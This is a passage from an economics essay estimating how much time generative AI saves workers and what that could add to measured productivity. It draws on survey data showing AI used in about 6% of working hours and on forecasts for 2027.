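The American survey suggests that slack explains only part of the gap, and that most of it comes from people not using AI for everything it can do. Workers now use AI in 6.3% of their hours. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes this use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. Hours that people never try to save can't turn into leisure or reports. If the tools would have worked, those hours are X-inefficiency in Leibenstein's sense, and saving them could bring a much larger gain than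 the 1.5% that firms might get from time already saved.

Use of AI at work has also grown faster than expected, though less dramatically. Most forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. He forecasts 12% by 2027. If people still saved a third of an hour for each hour of use, they would then be saving about 4% of all working time. Measured productivity would be 1.2% higher than without AI at a pass-through share of 0.3, and 3.3% higher at 0.8. Either gain could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the official figures. A larger gain would require AI to save much more time per hour of use, as agents that work unattended for most of a day should. The survey would be slow to show that change, because it does not distinguish workers whose agents save them five hours a week from those whose agents save them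 thirty.
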